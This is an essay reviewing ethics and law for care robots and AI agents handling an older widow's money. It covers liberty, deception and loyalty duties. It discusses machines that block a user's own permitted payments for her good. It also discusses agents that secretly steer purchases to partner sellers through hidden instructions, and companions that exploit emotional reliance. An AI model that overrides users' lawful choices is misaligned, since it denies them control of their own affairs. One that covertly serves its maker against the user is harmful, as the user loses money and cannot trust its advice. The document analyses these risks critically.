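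Their worry suggests an argument with three premises: adults have a right to take risks, a robot may misjudge what is dangerous, and stopping a person for her own good restricts her liberty even when the danger is real. It would follow that robots should have very limited power to overrule the people they look after. Sharkey and Sharkey themselves leave open how much robots may restrict what people do, which they call a difficult question. A machine that refuses to make a payment is the financial equivalent of a robot that restrains someone. Suppose the widow wants to give 2,000 pounds to repair the church roof, and her machine blocks the transfer because it looks like a scam. She can't spend her own money, even though nobody has physically restrained her.

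An absolute rule against interference would be hard to defend. Sharkey and Sharkey ask whether a robot should let somebody walk into heavy traffic. *The Rights and Wrongs of Robot Care* (2012) gives the example of an older person opening a drawer of kitchen knives. A carer should not leap on that person, but may be right to do so if the person has severe suicidal tendencies. How far a carer may go therefore depends on the person's condition, which somebody has to assess.

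A better solution, where it works, is to let the person overrule the machine. Sharkey and Sharkey describe a home that Orpwood and colleagues adapted for a man with dementia. The system turned off his cooker and taps if he left them running, but he could turn them back on. If he approached the front door at night, he heard a recording of his daughter encouraging him to go back to bed, and if he went out anyway, the system alerted staff in the building. A payment system could warn the widow about the church roof and then let her pay. This answers most of the objection about liberty, as long as she can understand the warning.

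Having the machine alert other people doesn't answer the objection about privacy, because the alerts also disclose what its user does. *Care Monitoring and Companionship* (Jenkins and Draper, 2015) describes tensions between older people, relatives and professional carers when a home robot acts as a monitor. A daughter who receives a message about every unusual payment will find out about the church roof, and perhaps about many things her mother would have preferred to keep private.

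One objection is that many older people meet others mainly through the help they receive, and would lose those visits if machines took over the work. Sparrow and Sparrow point out that isolated people may look forward to seeing the cleaner. They expect robots to replace staff, whatever the robots' designers intend, because wages made up 75–80% of operating costs in Australian homes for people with high care needs. They also think people would lose recognition as well as company. When a woman tells the cleaner where to put a chair, another person takes her wishes seriously, which a robot that moves the chair does not do.

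Isolation may also damage health. Sharkey and Sharkey cite a study by Wilson and colleagues that followed 823 older people in Chicago for about five years and found that lonelier people were more likely to develop Alzheimer's disease. This does not prove that loneliness causes the disease, since people in its early stages may withdraw from others before diagnosis.

But human help can be humiliating. Sharkey and Sharkey quote a woman who found her husband almost in tears in hospital because he had been asking for a urine bottle for an hour and a half. A nurse told her not to worry, as they would have changed the sheets. A machine under his own control would have been better. Robots can also bring people together. In a Japanese study, care home residents talked to one another more after Paro, a robot seal, arrived, and an 84-year-old man talked much more to his children once he had a robot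 dog to show them.

Help with bills probably brings older people less contact than help with washing or cleaning, but some see a son or a neighbour mainly because he comes to deal with the post. If a machine starts paying the bills and he stops coming, they lose company that a saving on the electricity tariff will not replace, though they probably gain if he comes for lunch instead. Nobody can tell from the machine's features which will happen, so the family would have to watch whether he keeps visiting.

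### Moral skill

In *Carebots and Caregivers* (2011), the philosopher of technology Shannon Vallor examines how care robots could affect the people who give care, rather than those who receive it. She argues that carers learn patience, empathy and reciprocity largely by caring for someone, including when it is tedious or unpleasant. Without practice, these virtues weaken, and some people may never acquire them. Vallor concludes that people who leave too much care to machines may become worse at it, and may lose qualities they need in the rest of their lives.

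People get some of the same practice from handling money together. A nephew who helps his widowed aunt with her bank statements finds out what worries her, and has to control his irritation when she repeats a question. She has to judge how generous she can afford to be when she lends him money, and how to refuse without humiliating him. If a machine sent him a polite refusal on her behalf, they would avoid an awkward conversation but lose a chance to learn how to have one. Dreiman adds that children owe care in return to the parents who raised them.

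Vallor accepts, though, that exhausted carers do not become virtuous by doing more work. Someone who has lifted her mother out of bed four times in a night may be kinder in the morning if a machine helps with the lifting. Vallor therefore opposes replacing carers, but her argument is compatible with machines that support them. It also depends on an empirical premise about how quickly virtues fade, which is harder to measure than a loss of practical skill. The conversation about the loan probably teaches more than any other task in the widow's finances, while paying the same electricity bill every month surely teaches very little patience.

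### Accountability

In *Do AIs Dream of Electric Duties?*, Rhee (2026) discusses whether an AI system could manage a company. Managers have power over other people's interests, so the law imposes duties on them and holds them accountable for any breach. Rhee argues that no firm should be run by a person who is free of such duties, or by an autonomous thing that can't be bound by them. He calls an AI system that cannot fulfil a manager's core legal duty a "nonstarter", however well it runs the business.

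Rhee leaves open the possibility of AI managers in the future. The system would first have to be capable of being a legal person, which requires changes in both technology and law. Owners could then impose by contract the duties of a fiduciary, someone legally obliged to act for another's benefit. They could also require their own approval for specific matters, monitor the system closely and keep the power to remove it. Rhee expects owners to monitor it properly if they may have to pay for the harm it does to others.

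His argument needs some changes before it applies to households. The widow owes no fiduciary duty to shareholders when she pays her electricity bill. She may waste her own money, and the law does not require her to compare suppliers. If she orders a payment and the machine carries it out, the decision is hers, so a machine without duties is not in charge of her affairs. A mistake may still lead to a dispute with the bank or the machine's maker.

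A machine with standing authority is in a position much more like a manager's, and the premise about power over another person's interests holds. Rhee's safeguards may also work less well for a widow who misplaces letters than for a company's owners, who can hire accountants and read quarterly reports. The problem is worse for substitute decisions, because she can neither approve nor supervise them.

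A company or a relative, rather than the machine, could answer for everything it does, as a haulage firm answers for its lorries, and the law may develop ways to arrange this. But somebody would have to accept that responsibility in advance. According to Buchanan's review, Weizenbaum also worried that people stop feeling responsible for decisions once a program makes them. A son who would be ashamed to sell his mother's house too cheaply might feel much less ashamed if the machine had set the price.

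### What the objections would rule out

The objections limit a machine's role more for some of the widow's four requests than for others. Liberty and contact have separate rows in the table because they lead to different results.

| Objection | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement | A machine deciding on the loan or the house | Paying the bill, and changing supplier on terms she has set |
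| Deception | Any authority she grants because she thinks the machine cares about her | All the same tasks, if she knows what the machine is |
| Liberty | Blocking her payments, or selling the house against her will | Warnings that she can overrule |
| Contact | Any task that brings her a visitor she would otherwise lose, even the bill | Tasks she has always done alone |
| Moral skill | Handling the loan for her and her nephew | Routine payments, and help for tired relatives |
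| Accountability | Standing authority and substitute decisions for which no person answers | Single payments that she orders |

Of the objections in the table, only deception and loss of human contact can count against letting a machine pay a woman's electricity bill, and neither applies if she understands what the machine is and nobody stops visiting her. Weizenbaum's and Rhee's arguments are strongest against substitute decisions, though Rhee's also applies to standing authority.

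Suppose the widow's machine is as flawless as the judge the law article assumes. It never makes a mistake, nobody can trick it, and it serves only her interests. Accountability would then matter much less, because there would be no losses to answer for. Sharkey and Sharkey's worry that the machine might mistake a gift for a scam would no longer apply. But the widow would still have the right to make an unwise gift, so even a perfect machine could not simply block it.

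Better machines would leave the objections about deception, contact and moral skill almost unchanged. Paying bills correctly would not make a machine fond of anyone. Relatives would have even less reason to visit and help, so they would get less practice at caring for someone. In *Robots in aged care*, Sparrow (2015) imagines people in advanced old age cared for entirely by robots. He calls this a dystopia because he thinks welfare has objective elements and does not consist only of happiness. Someone who measures welfare by how people feel will not be persuaded, and better machines would not settle that disagreement.

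Weizenbaum's objection depends partly on what would count as a mistake. An electricity bill has a correct amount, but whether to lend the nephew 5,000 pounds depends on what the widow wants to do for him, and she may not know until she has thought about it. Even a perfect machine could only predict her answer, and it would be simpler to ask her while she can still give one. Once she can't, a good prediction of what she would have wanted might be better than anything her relatives could offer. Weizenbaum would still have refused to let a machine decide, and his position is hardest to accept in this case.

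## The case for limited authority, and the design principles that go with it

Supporters of limited authority think the widow can hand over most of the work on her affairs and still make the decisions that matter. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes execution (how much of a task the machine carries out) from collaboration (how far the person stays involved), leadership (how much the machine directs the work) and authority (whether important actions still need a person's approval). The widow's machine could do nearly all the execution by reading her electricity bill, comparing it with last winter's, finding a cheaper supplier and filling in the forms. She would keep all the authority, because the machine could not switch suppliers unless she said yes.

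The separation is less clean in practice, because whoever prepares a choice also shapes it. If the machine compares forty tariffs and shows her two, it has rejected thirty-eight without asking her. She may be happy with that for electricity, but if the machine presents only one care home and one buyer for the house, it leaves her very little to decide. Limited authority therefore needs rules about how a machine behaves and presents options, as well as when it must stop and ask.

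### How much people would hand over

Between April and July 2026, Wheeler and colleagues surveyed 289 adults in the United States who had used AI before. They described 45 tasks, five in each of nine areas of life, and each person rated one randomly chosen task per area. The main question was how much of the task people would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it. Answers ranged from "none" (0) to "the entire amount" (4).

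Personal finance averaged 2.07, almost exactly "a moderate amount". Travel was highest at 2.40 and mental health lowest at 1.51. But people were divided on finance, with 17.0% saying they would delegate the entire task and 18.7% none of it. Both shares are slightly larger than those across all nine areas (15.0% and 16.0%), so any single default would suit many people badly.

The finance tasks were also fairly low-risk. They covered analysing financial reports, bringing accounts together in one place, managing subscriptions, budgeting and keeping track of credit. None involved paying a bill, making a loan or investing savings, although managing subscriptions included cancelling and renewing them. The 17.0% is therefore not an estimate of how many people would let a machine spend their money. The survey PYMNTS reported, in which 6% would let an agent buy on its own, comes closer.

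Trust was the strongest predictor of people's willingness to delegate a task to AI. Each additional point of trust on a five-point scale went with a 0.47-point increase in willingness, with other answers held constant. People were also more willing to delegate if they wanted the AI to lead (0.20), had used AI for the same task before (0.16) or expected to save money (0.07), and slightly less willing if they worried about a less fulfilling life (−0.08). People worried about privacy as much in finance as in mental health, and more than in any other area, but these worries did not predict willingness after accounting for trust and the other factors. These are correlations, and people may trust a machine more because they already want to use it. Still, if trust leads people to delegate, a companion machine that gains trust by being pleasant could gain authority over people's money even if it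 isn't good at managing it.

Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often want "bounded autonomy", in which the AI does much of the work and a person keeps the final say. Their evidence comes from 2,156 written answers about how the AI should do the task. Of these, 48.0% called for the AI to carry out the task or produce the result, 66.2% called for it to help or work alongside the person, and 25.6% called for both. One participant wanted a scheduling agent to "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". But only 8.8% of the answers explicitly left review, approval or a final decision to the person. Other participants may have taken their veto for granted, but the answers don't show whether they did. The survey is much stronger evidence that people want help than that they want approval steps.

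It also provides little evidence about people like the widow. About 90% of the participants were under 55, and 88% considered themselves at least moderately knowledgeable about AI. They judged imaginary tasks, so they did not experience a machine paying the wrong person or interrupting dinner to ask about a parking charge.

### Where to put an approval step

An approval step can catch mistakes, but it takes up attention, so its value depends on how often the machine errs and what an error costs. Suppose, with invented figures, that the widow's machine makes 40 payments a month and gets 1% of them wrong, by choosing the wrong amount or payee. If the errors are independent of one another, the chance of at least one in a month is

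1 − 0.99^40 ≈ 0.33

or about 33%. She should expect nearly five errors a year from a machine that is right 99% of the time.

She could check everything. Suppose that each request costs her 50 pence worth of attention and that she always catches the error if there is one. Forty requests a month would then cost her the equivalent of 20 pounds, mostly spent confirming that nothing is wrong. Asking is worthwhile only when it saves more than it costs:

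error rate × share of errors she catches × loss she cannot recover > cost of asking

With these figures, asking is worthwhile when 0.01 × 1 × loss exceeds 0.50 pounds, so the machine should ask whenever the unrecoverable loss would be more than 50 pounds. If only five of the forty payments are above that limit, the requests cost her 2.50 pounds a month.

The limit depends a good deal on the assumptions. The table gives the limit as a payment size, assuming that a mistaken payment puts the whole sum at risk.

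| Situation | Ask when the payment exceeds |
|---|---|
| 1% errors, nothing recoverable, she catches every error | £50 |
| She can recover half the loss | £100 |
| She catches only half the errors | £100 |
| She can recover half the loss and catches half the errors | £200 |
| Asking costs her £2, because she finds the screen hard to read | £200 |
| The payee is new, and 5% of such payments are wrong | £10 |

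Whether the money can be recovered matters more than the size of the payment. If an electricity supplier credits any overpayment, the machine can pay a 140-pound bill because the user stands to lose almost nothing permanently. If a caller persuades her to order 60 pounds' worth of gift cards and read out the codes, she will probably never get the money back. A flat spending cap of 100 pounds would block the electricity payment and allow the gift cards.

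Under the formula, the machine should ask the widow less often if she catches only half of the errors, because each request does less good. Fewer requests don't make her safer, so somebody should add another kind of protection, such as a delay during which she can cancel, or a second person who looks at large payments. Asking more often could even make her check less carefully, since people who face many requests may begin to approve them without reading.

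The formula also treats errors as independent, which is no longer true if someone takes control of the machine or the same fault affects every payment. Forty payments of 49 pounds a month, each just under the limit, would normally lose her an average of 19.60 pounds (40 × 0.01 × 49). A thief who controlled all forty could take 1,960 pounds. So the machine needs a monthly limit as well as a limit on each payment, and a list of payees it may pay without asking.

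Large losses need more caution than their size in pounds suggests, because losing 5,000 pounds hurts someone who lives on her savings more than a hundred times as much as losing 50. Whoever sets the limit also needs to know how often the machine pays the wrong person. The widow can judge what her attention is worth to her, but the maker is in a much better position to know the error rate. Unless the maker publishes that rate for ordinary and for new payees, she has to guess it when she sets the limit.

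The machine has to ask her about the loan and the house, however low its error rate, because it can't be right or wrong about what she wants until she has worked that out. It would still have to ask even if answering took her a whole afternoon.

### Robots as tools, with somebody responsible

Spending limits do nothing about a machine that flatters the widow into saying yes. The British effort to write rules for the makers and users of robots began in September 2010, when two research councils, the EPSRC and the AHRC, brought together people from technology, industry, the arts, law and the social sciences. Boden, Bryson and colleagues (2016), in *Principles of Robotics*, formally published the five rules that came out of the meeting. In plain words:

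1. Nobody should design robots solely or mainly to kill or harm people, except for national security.
2. People, not robots, are responsible agents. Designers and operators should make robots comply with existing law and fundamental rights, including privacy.
3. Robots are products, and their makers should ensure that they are safe and secure.
4. Nobody should design a robot deceptively in order to exploit vulnerable users. Its machine nature should be transparent.
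5. It should be possible to find out who is legally responsible for any robot.

The fourth rule is the most useful to the widow. Boden and colleagues feared that a manufacturer could claim its robot had needs or desires, and charge people who had become attached to it for meeting them. A machine would break the rule if it asked her to pay for an upgrade because it had been feeling tired. It could still give an impression of intelligence, provided that she could "lift the curtain" and find out what it was and what its maker built it to do. The machine would lose some of its charm, and there would perhaps be an awkward conversation each time she forgot what it was.

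It is less clear whom the rule protects. *Vulnerable users* (2017) questions whether the rule is right about the nature of robots and their relationship with people. The word "vulnerable" is also hard to apply, because the widow may be as sharp as her nephew in the morning and easily confused by the evening. A rule against exploitative deception of anyone would be simpler.

Under the fifth rule, she would have a name to write to if 300 pounds disappeared. Boden and colleagues preferred the British register of car keepers to the treatment of dogs, which nobody had to register. Wilks took the law on dogs as his model. The car register is better for a lost payment, because she needs to know at once whom to ask for her money, without first arguing about whether her machine had a history of bad behaviour. But a register takes money and administration, and the rules also allow users to share the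 blame. If she loosened a setting and forgot about it, part of the loss might be hers.

The third rule is more open to dispute than it sounds, because what counts as safe depends on how people characterise the task, as Boddington (2016) points out in *ESPCR Principles of Robotics*. A safe machine never misses a bill if its task is to pay bills on time, but it sometimes holds a payment back if its task is to protect the widow's savings.

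Joanna Bryson, who helped draft the rules, had argued for treating robots as tools well before most of her colleagues. In *Robots Should Be Slaves*, her chapter in Wilks's 2010 book, she wrote that makers should build and market robots as slaves, not "companion peers", and that the law should treat them the same way. She meant that robots should extend people's abilities and serve people's goals. She later said in Imaginary Worlds' *The Robot Uprising* that she regretted the word "slaves", because people could not separate it from the history of human slavery and thought she was recommending that we treat humanlike creatures badly.

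Her underlying worry, stated in the abstract of *Robots should be slaves*, is that people who humanise robots make worse decisions about where resources and responsibility should go. In *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics*, Bryson (2016) recalls striking agreement among the academics at the meeting that the greatest moral hazard of robots was their charisma, together with people's eagerness to invest their own identity in machines. She thought this confusion allowed companies and governments to set robots up as responsible for human lives, or even as substitutes for them.

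If the widow's machine were treated as a tool, its maker could not answer her complaint by saying that the machine had decided, and the machine could not be a party to her affairs, with a claim on her sympathy or savings. But a tool does what its owner wants, so if a man on the telephone convinces her that her savings are in danger and she orders the machine to move them to his account, it will. Bryson's view leaves room for the machine to warn her, since a smoke alarm is also a tool, but gives much less support for letting it refuse.

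### Wilks's restrained companion

Wilks wanted a companion rather than a tool, but in *On being a Victorian Companion* he suggests that users may not want companions that express emotions immediately, and that the restrained personality of a Victorian lady's companion may be a better model. For the widow, this restraint rules out a machine that sounds hurt when she rejects its advice, pleads on the nephew's behalf, or sulks when she gives the electricity account to her daughter. This may protect her better than reminding her that it is a machine, because people who know what a robot is can still feel sorry for it.

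Discretion is part of the same character. Wilks expected companions to communicate with one another and saw no reason in principle why they should not handle secrets sensitively. The widow's machine could then arrange lunch with the nephew's machine without mentioning her savings. But discretion being possible in principle is not very reassuring, and somebody would have to test the particular machine first.

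A restrained machine may also be duller company, which matters if the widow is lonely. Wilks admitted that users' preferences count for a lot here, and that it is unclear whether they even want polite companions. If she likes a machine that gossips and fusses over her, a maker that insists on reserve is imposing its own taste. A reasonable compromise would let her choose how the machine talks in ordinary conversation but keep approval requests plain. It would state the payee, the sum and what happens if she says no, without any hint of disappointment.

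Wilks suggests that a companion might gradually come to resemble its owner in voice, face and memories. This is harder to accept once money is involved, because a bank employee who heard the widow's voice on the telephone could easily believe she was giving the instruction herself. The British transparency rule protects the user from mistaking a machine for a person, and the widow would need the same protection to extend to the people who deal with her.

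### ElliQ's code and the ban on finances

Intuition Robotics, the maker of ElliQ, avoids most of these problems by keeping the robot away from money. *Building a companion* (Berlinger, Ackerman and colleagues, 2026) explains that ElliQ can keep track of medicines, notify a carer if its user feels unwell and offer to set up a call. It cannot access or manage financial data, "even if asked to do so by the user". This ban appears in the paper's description of the product but is not one of the six principles in the company's code of ethics, which the paper reprints in full. The principles would still be useful for a machine that did handle money.

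| Principle | What it would rule out for the widow | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency and authenticity | Letting her think she is talking to a human being | Reminders that may spoil an enjoyable conversation |
| Benevolence and wellbeing | Recommending a supplier that is bad for her | Somebody has to judge what is good for her |
| Trustful relationship | Using her affection to sell her extra services | Income for the maker, which may charge more for the robot |
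| Human connection first | Filling her day with its own overtures | Less company on days when nobody else is free |
| Control of private data | Telling her daughter about a payment without permission | A later warning if somebody is cheating her |
| Etiquette and dignity | Discussing her savings while the nephew is in the room | Sensors that notice who is there |

The company added the second principle in 2026. According to the code, users often trust and follow the robot's unprompted recommendations, so their wishes should govern these recommendations "when possible". The company evidently believes that its robot influences people, but the phrase "when possible" lets the company decide when following a user's wishes is impossible.

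The team discussed whether a carer who had bought a robot for an older person should have a claim on what it recorded, and decided that the user should control the data. If a carer suggests a goal, the robot has to get the user's agreement before promoting it, although health professionals she connects to the robot can set some goals themselves, such as instructions about medicines. A similar rule for money would have spoiled the nephew's trick, because the machine would have told his aunt that the loan was his suggestion and asked whether she wanted to make it.

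Two of the article's seven authors work for Intuition Robotics, which makes ElliQ. Dor Skuler is its chief executive and co-founder, and Gili Ilan is an employee. Two of the authors also wrote or contributed to the company documents that the article analyses. The article discloses these ties, and its method is a close reading of those documents. It is therefore good evidence of what the company has promised, but it doesn't show how ElliQ behaves in people's homes when things go wrong. The financial ban is easier to believe than the other promises because any user could test it by asking the robot to pay a bill.

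Under the ban, the robot can't pay the widow's electricity bill, lend money to the nephew or handle the proceeds of the house. ElliQ could remind her that a bill was due if she had told it the date, and could encourage her to ring her daughter about it. A visitor who tricks the robot can't use it to get into her account, and the robot's influence over her gives it no direct access to her savings. The ban is also much easier to verify than a promise to use financial data kindly. But she still has to get the bills paid. If she gives her bank card to a relative because the robot can't help, she takes on a different risk, which AARP's estimates of theft by relatives and acquaintances suggest is not small.

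### Four values for a relationship with an assistant

Intuition Robotics wrote its code for one product, but in *The Code That Binds Us*, Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024) look for minimum standards that any relationship between a user and an AI assistant should meet. Five of the six authors list a Google affiliation, and the sixth is Shannon Vallor, who argued that people learn moral skill by caring for one another. The paper starts from four values that make relationships between people acceptable (benefit, flourishing, autonomy and care) and examines how an assistant could violate each. The authors acknowledge that their account draws on Western philosophy.

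Benefit means a relationship should not consistently burden people more than it helps them. Manzini and colleagues want developers to test how accurate an assistant's advice is and whether users follow it when it is wrong. A maker would then have to measure the error rate of its mortgage or tariff advice before offering it to the widow, rather than discover it from her losses. The tests would delay the product, and somebody would have to pay for them.

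Flourishing concerns a person's development over a longer period. An assistant that always agrees with its user gives her no reason to question herself, so this value counts against a machine that calls the loan generous one day and the refusal wise the next. But an 82-year-old may not want a household machine to try to improve her by contradicting her. Manzini and colleagues don't insist that it should, and they leave open whether an assistant should follow a user's immediate preferences or her long-term interests, which is perhaps the hardest thing for a designer to decide.

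Autonomy requires valid consent, which in medical ethics means that the person has the capacity to decide, is not coerced and has enough information. Manzini and colleagues doubt that accepting terms and conditions at the start is enough, because nobody can foresee on the first day everything a general assistant may do. On that view, ticking one box can't count as permission for years of payments. They also say that developers should not deliberately make users emotionally dependent, for example by having the assistant claim to have missed them. They want users to have real control, but without the consent process "being overtaxing". They don't say how many requests are too many, but the approval arithmetic gives one way to work that out, at least for payments.

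In their discussion of care, Manzini and colleagues consider what happens when a service ends. In early 2023 Luka discontinued some features of its Replika companions, and users said it was like losing a best friend. People can also depend on a service for practical help. Manzini and colleagues imagine a visually impaired person who declines a place on an assistance programme because an AI assistant already guides him around the city. The widow might likewise tell her neighbour that she no longer needs help with the post, then learn that the bill-paying service will close at the end of the month.

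They think developers who take on such needs should commit to limiting the harm if they withdraw the service. For the widow, this would mean several months' notice, a printed list of payees and due dates, and help moving to another provider. The maker would have to set money aside for this from the start, which may keep small companies out of the market. A company that goes bankrupt can't keep the promise, and one that changes its mind may break it unless the law makes it enforceable.

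The four values are rather loose tests. Manzini and colleagues recommend exploring ways to measure emotional dependence but offer no measure or pass mark, so two honest developers could disagree about whether the same machine passes.

### What the standards cover

Published standards are more concrete, but they cover only part of the problem. BS 8611 is a British guide to the ethical design and application of robots, and Boden and colleagues note that its 2016 edition incorporates the five British rules. ISO 13482, an international safety standard for personal care robots, mainly addresses physical hazards. IEEE 7014, from the engineers' association IEEE, covers systems that imitate empathy.

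A robot that knocked the widow over while carrying her tea could fail ISO 13482, but that standard doesn't cover software that empties her account. IEEE 7014 is more relevant to a machine that sounds pleased when she approves a payment. BS 8611 addresses deception and responsibility, but it is a guide to what designers should consider and doesn't stop anyone from selling a machine that ignores it. None of the three specifies when a machine must stop and ask before making a payment. Assessment against any of them also takes staff and time, which a large manufacturer can spare more easily than a new one.

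### When the principles conflict

Intuition Robotics says in the introduction to its code that the user's wishes guide "all interactions and decision making". A user who tells ElliQ to pay her electricity bill has expressed a wish about her own money, but the robot can't carry it out. Berlinger and colleagues do not discuss this conflict.

The company can reply that it has chosen not to offer a service. A hairdresser who refuses to fill in tax returns doesn't violate anybody's autonomy. This argument is persuasive as long as the widow can get her bills paid another way. It is less persuasive if a public agency gives her one machine and she couldn't cope with learning a second, because the company's choice of features then determines how she has to live.

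A better defence is that if the widow tells a robot she is fond of that she would like it to handle her savings, the robot's own conversation may have led her to want this. That is a good reason to stop the machine from gaining new powers by asking for them, but a poor reason to refuse an electricity payment that she arranged with her bank while her daughter was beside her. The rules could let her expand the machine's authority only when she is away from it, with another person present and a few days' delay, and let her reduce it at any time by telling the machine to stop.

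Privacy conflicts with protection in much the same way. If the machine notices that the widow is paying a stranger every week, her control over her private data means it should not tell her daughter without permission, while benevolence might favour calling the daughter. The conflict disappears if the widow has already named someone for the machine to alert. If she has refused to name anyone, the machine should respect that, and she accepts a greater risk of losing money.

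Obedience and protection conflict most when she orders a payment that looks like a mistake. A machine treated as a tool would make the payment, while one acting for her good might refuse. A delay avoids some of the difficulty. Suppose that any payment above 50 pounds to a new payee waits until the next morning, and that she can cancel it by telling the machine. In the approval formula, this increases the share of the loss that she can recover. The church would get its 2,000 pounds for the roof a day late, but she would have the evening to mention the man on the telephone to someone and cancel his payment if it seemed suspicious.

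## The case for a legal duty of loyalty

A night's delay gives the widow time to cancel a payment to a fraudster, but it doesn't help when her machine recommends an energy tariff because the supplier pays the machine's maker. She sees nothing wrong with the recommendation and approves it. Such a conflict of interest can cost her a little money every month without breaching any spending cap. Supporters of a duty of loyalty therefore think that whose interests a machine serves matters more than how much it may decide.

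They also doubt that telling her about the conflict would be enough. Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026), in *Designing Loyalty*, an issue brief from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, point out that disclosure helps only people who have the time and skill to evaluate it and another provider to turn to. A user may also never see the offers her agent rejected.

### What a human agent owes

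The duty of loyalty comes from the law of agency, which covers people who act for others. Agency arises when one person, the principal, agrees that another, the agent, will act on her behalf and under her control, and the agent agrees to do so. Lawyers use "agent" to mean a person or a company, so "human agent" is a safer term when software is also involved. American courts often rely on the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of the case law by the American Law Institute.

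A human agent may do only what he has authority to do, but few principals spell everything out. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) describes a manager who tells an assistant to get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning, and then gets on the phone. The assistant sends it by FedEx for $150, although UPS would have cost $100 and the post $75. He probably had implied authority, because he could reasonably believe that the manager cared more about speed than price. *AI Agents and the Law*, an earlier paper by Riedl and Desai, describes a similar case with a $100 limit, where an assistant who spent $150 might have to pay the extra $50 himself.

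Sellers need protection too. If the manager led a supplier to believe that the assistant may place orders, the assistant has apparent authority, and the manager must honour an order even if she privately forbade it.

Loyalty means the human agent acts for the principal's benefit in everything connected with the job. If a principal sends her agent to buy 100 widgets for $10,000 and he finds them for $9,000, he may not keep the difference. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) lists the main prohibitions in the Restatement. A human agent may not profit from the principal's transactions, help the other side in a deal, compete with her, or use her property or confidential information for his own purposes. The duty also lets her write shorter instructions, since she doesn't have to foresee every way he might exploit a gap in them.

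A separate duty of care requires the competence and diligence that human agents normally show in similar work, and more from those with special skills. A human agent must also tell the principal what she would want to know, keep her property apart from his own and account for it.

Software can't owe any of these duties. It can't agree to act for someone, it has no legal personality and no money to pay damages, and the threat of punishment doesn't deter it as it might a person. Desai and Riedl, like Bryson, worry that companies could otherwise blame their software. Air Canada tried this before a Canadian tribunal, arguing that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal held the airline liable.

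That leaves the developer that trains the underlying model, the deployer that offers the service, and the user. If the law makes only the user responsible, nobody owes her loyalty and she bears any losses herself. But a son who uses a machine to manage his mother's money on her instructions is her legal agent, so he owes her loyalty and care whatever software he uses.

### Paying 450 dollars instead of 425

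Riedl and Desai describe a user who asks an AI agent to buy an item for less than $500. The agent finds one seller offering it for $450 and another for $425, and buys it for $450 because the agent's maker has a deal with that seller. The user gets what she asked for within her limit, so the agent has stayed within its authority. She may never learn about the cheaper offer. A human agent who did this would have broken the duty of loyalty.

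A company can make its shopping agent favor certain sellers through an instruction that the user doesn't see. AI companies usually add such text to each request, and OpenAI's February 2025 specification ranked the platform's instructions first, then the developer's, then the user's. Riedl and Desai accept this order for a shop's own assistant, which works for the shop. It becomes a problem when a company offers an agent to shop for the user and secretly tells it which sellers to prefer.

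A receipt for $450 doesn't prove disloyalty, though. The search may have missed the cheaper offer, which might be a failure of care. Or the cheaper seller may have refused returns, in which case an honest human agent could have made the same choice. Riedl and Desai also consider an agent that pays more because its training led it to favour a seller committed to ending animal cruelty. They count this as disloyal too, although the maker earns nothing from it. That seems right unless the user shares the aim, because the agent spent an extra $25 of her money without asking her.

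Almost nobody would sue over $25. If the agent did the same in a million purchases, buyers would lose $25 million, and the maker would collect $45 million at a hypothetical commission of 10%. Agency law has a suitable remedy, since a court can make a disloyal human agent hand over a secret commission even when it exceeds the principal's loss. Under that rule, each user could claim $45, which still wouldn't pay for a lawyer.

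### Five proposals

Kolt's main contribution is explaining why the problem is hard to solve. Evidence that AI agents pursue their own interests is limited, but companies with commercial interests make them, so nobody can assume that they serve their users. People usually control human agents by paying them well, watching them and suing them. Kolt doubts these methods will work on systems that make decisions very quickly, for huge numbers of users, and in ways nobody can interpret. He discusses a rebuttable presumption of disloyalty, under which an AI agent would have to explain how its actions served the user.

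Desai and Riedl would use agency law as a specification for engineers instead of applying it directly to software. Developers already train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and Desai and Riedl would add loyalty to the user and disclosure that an AI agent is acting for someone. They also want agents to explain any irreversible action before taking it, so that the user can correct a misunderstanding. If researchers can develop rigorous tests for conflicts of interest, a statute might protect companies that pass them. Engineers could start on much of this immediately, but a company that earns well from commissions has little reason to train conflicts of interest out of its agents unless it is forced to.

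The remaining proposals differ most on whether courts can create this duty. Marks, in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law*, thinks they already can. Courts have long identified fiduciary relationships in new settings by looking at the facts. For an AI system, Marks would consider how the company markets and designs it, how it presents itself in conversation and how users rely on it. The deployer would then owe loyalty, care and confidentiality within the job the system had taken on, and couldn't use standard terms of service to avoid these duties. The duty of loyalty would forbid kickbacks and the exploitation of users' emotional reliance.

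The law professors Jack Balkin and Jonathan Zittrain earlier proposed treating digital platforms as "information fiduciaries", but the idea never took hold in law. Marks thinks this is because platforms lacked a defined purpose, real delegation and the kind of trust that makes users vulnerable. Companies now encourage that trust by marketing AI systems as advisers, therapists and companions.

Genasci Smith and colleagues doubt that courts will get there alone, because agency requires the principal to control the agent's actions directly, and a user doesn't control the company behind her software. They want Congress to make developers and deployers fiduciaries, starting with regulated sectors such as finance and health care. The companies would have four obligations:

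1. Disclose referral fees and other commercial ties that could influence the agent.
2. Keep the agent from steering users towards the company's own products or partners against their interests.
3. Use what the agent learns only to carry out the user's instructions, unless she gives informed consent to something else.
4. Obtain the user's consent before certain high-stakes actions.

The third obligation would apply even if the user lost nothing, just as a lawyer may not use a client's secrets to trade shares. The fourth brings back the approval step, but only where mistakes are severe and hard to reverse. The model is the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974, the American pensions law, which makes a company a fiduciary only to the extent that it performs certain functions.

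Erickson (2026) argues in *Who Does Your AI Work For?* that a conversational agent designed to feel like a trusted adviser takes on an adviser's responsibilities, which are to consider the user's best interests, deal openly with conflicts and protect her privacy. A company funded by payday lenders, for example, would have to disclose this when a user asked its agent about a small-business loan. If a conflict were bad enough, the agent might refuse to answer, and explain why. Bryson's supporters would object that a tool can't be a fiduciary. Erickson replies that the companies can bear the duty, and that an agent, unlike a hammer, builds a relationship with its user and advises her on every part of her life.

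| Proposal | Where the duty comes from | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Kolt | Principles from agency law and economics | New technical and legal infrastructure |
| Desai and Riedl | Agency law, used as a specification | Developers train and test for loyalty |
| Marks | Marketing, design, self-presentation and reliance | Courts apply existing doctrine |
| Genasci Smith and colleagues | A statute limited to delegated tasks | Congress passes it |
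| Erickson | Human-like design as an adviser | Companies change their designs, and the law holds them to it |

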